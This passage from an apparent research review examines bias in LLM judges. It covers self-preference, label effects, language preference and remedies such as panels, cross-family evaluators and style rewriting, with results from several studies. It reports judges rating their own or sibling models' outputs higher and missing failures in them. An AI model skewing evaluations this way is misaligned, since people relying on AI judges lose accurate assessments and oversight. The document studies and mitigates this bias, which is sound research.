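Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose from ready-made sentences. Each model picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, and did this 30 times. All ten then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the source 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

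Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other model also rated its selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each evaluator, the average advantage was 0.181. It fell to 0.003 without two evaluators that gave almost everything the same scores. A separate analysis that kept all ten evaluators and let the effect vary by evaluator also found no significant self-preference.

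Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own selections should be familiar to it. However, every selection used sentences from the same list, so the experiment removed the differences in wording that make a model's own text more predictable. The result is therefore equally consistent with a bias towards familiar wording and with no bias.

A second experiment found that labels alone could create a bias. An evaluator gave a selection 0.43 points more when the prompt described it as the evaluator's own than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. Whether the label was true made no difference. Labels also affected ratings of research proposals, raising overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but slightly lowering feasibility scores.

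### Bias between languages

Predictability also does not explain some preferences between languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, most models favoured the English answer whether or not it was correct.

For M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual model trained for evaluation, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Adding the language of the answers to the regression explained more of the variation, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

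The perplexity values in this study are noisy. To avoid penalising answers for an unfamiliar format, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one in the evaluator's usual style. They acknowledge that errors in the rewriting could exaggerate the role of language. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between languages, because a tokeniser may split Yoruba words into many more pieces than English ones. Some of the remaining language effect may therefore come from differences in predictability that the perplexity values missed.

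### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest precaution is to choose an evaluator from a different family than the candidates. In Awuni and colleagues' data, this would avoid an average same-family advantage of 6.7 points. Switching to a sibling model isn't enough, because on LiveCodeBench GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to miss a failure in code from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as in code from unrelated models. An evaluator from a different family can still be biased, as the results from evaluators trained on XSUM show.

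Panels of evaluators reduce this bias, though unevenly. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five evaluators from different model families. The table shows the LiveCodeBench ratio for each model's code when the model judged it alone and when the panel judged it.

| Model | Judging itself | Judged by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
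| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

GPT-5's vote alone can't explain the panel's remaining ratio of 4.18 for GPT-5, because at least two other models had to make the same mistake. GPT-5's faulty code was apparently harder for all of them to judge, which suggests that 20.15 overstates GPT-5's partiality. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the panel didn't significantly change the ratio for any of the five models.

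Voting can't remove errors that the panel members share. The evaluators agreed with one another more often than chance would predict even on criteria that every model had failed, so they tended to miss the same failures. Pombal and colleagues' regressions don't support their claim that the panels succeeded mainly because of accurate members. The regressions were run on the members' individual ratios, which were higher in panels with more accurate members.

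Which evaluators are on a panel can also affect which candidate wins. When Awuni and colleagues used a panel in which one evaluator shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of results differed from those of a panel balanced across the four families. Part of that difference comes from changing the panel at all, since removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results.

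Rewriting the candidates in a common style also reduces the bias. In *Beyond the Surface*, another model rewrote both replies in the same "attractive" style before the evaluators compared them. The bias score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. This method works for comparing content, but it removes differences in style that a user may want to evaluate.

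Adjusting verdicts for likelihood has weaker support. Ohi and colleagues reduced the bias by changing the examples in the prompt, which requires human ratings. The reduction was large only for Llama 2 on data-to-text. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving an evaluator less weight on texts to which it assigns very high probability, but they didn't test this. Any such adjustment also risks penalising good text, because some texts get a high probability for the same reasons that make them good.

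A likelihood score can't be adjusted this way, because subtracting the candidate's likelihood would leave nothing. Subtracting a baseline, as PMI does, removes only the part of the score that doesn't depend on the source. The best-supported precaution is to give the evaluator a reference, since Liu, Moosavi and Lin found a weaker advantage when the evaluator had one. If there is no reference, the evaluator should not share a model family or fine-tuning data with any system it compares.
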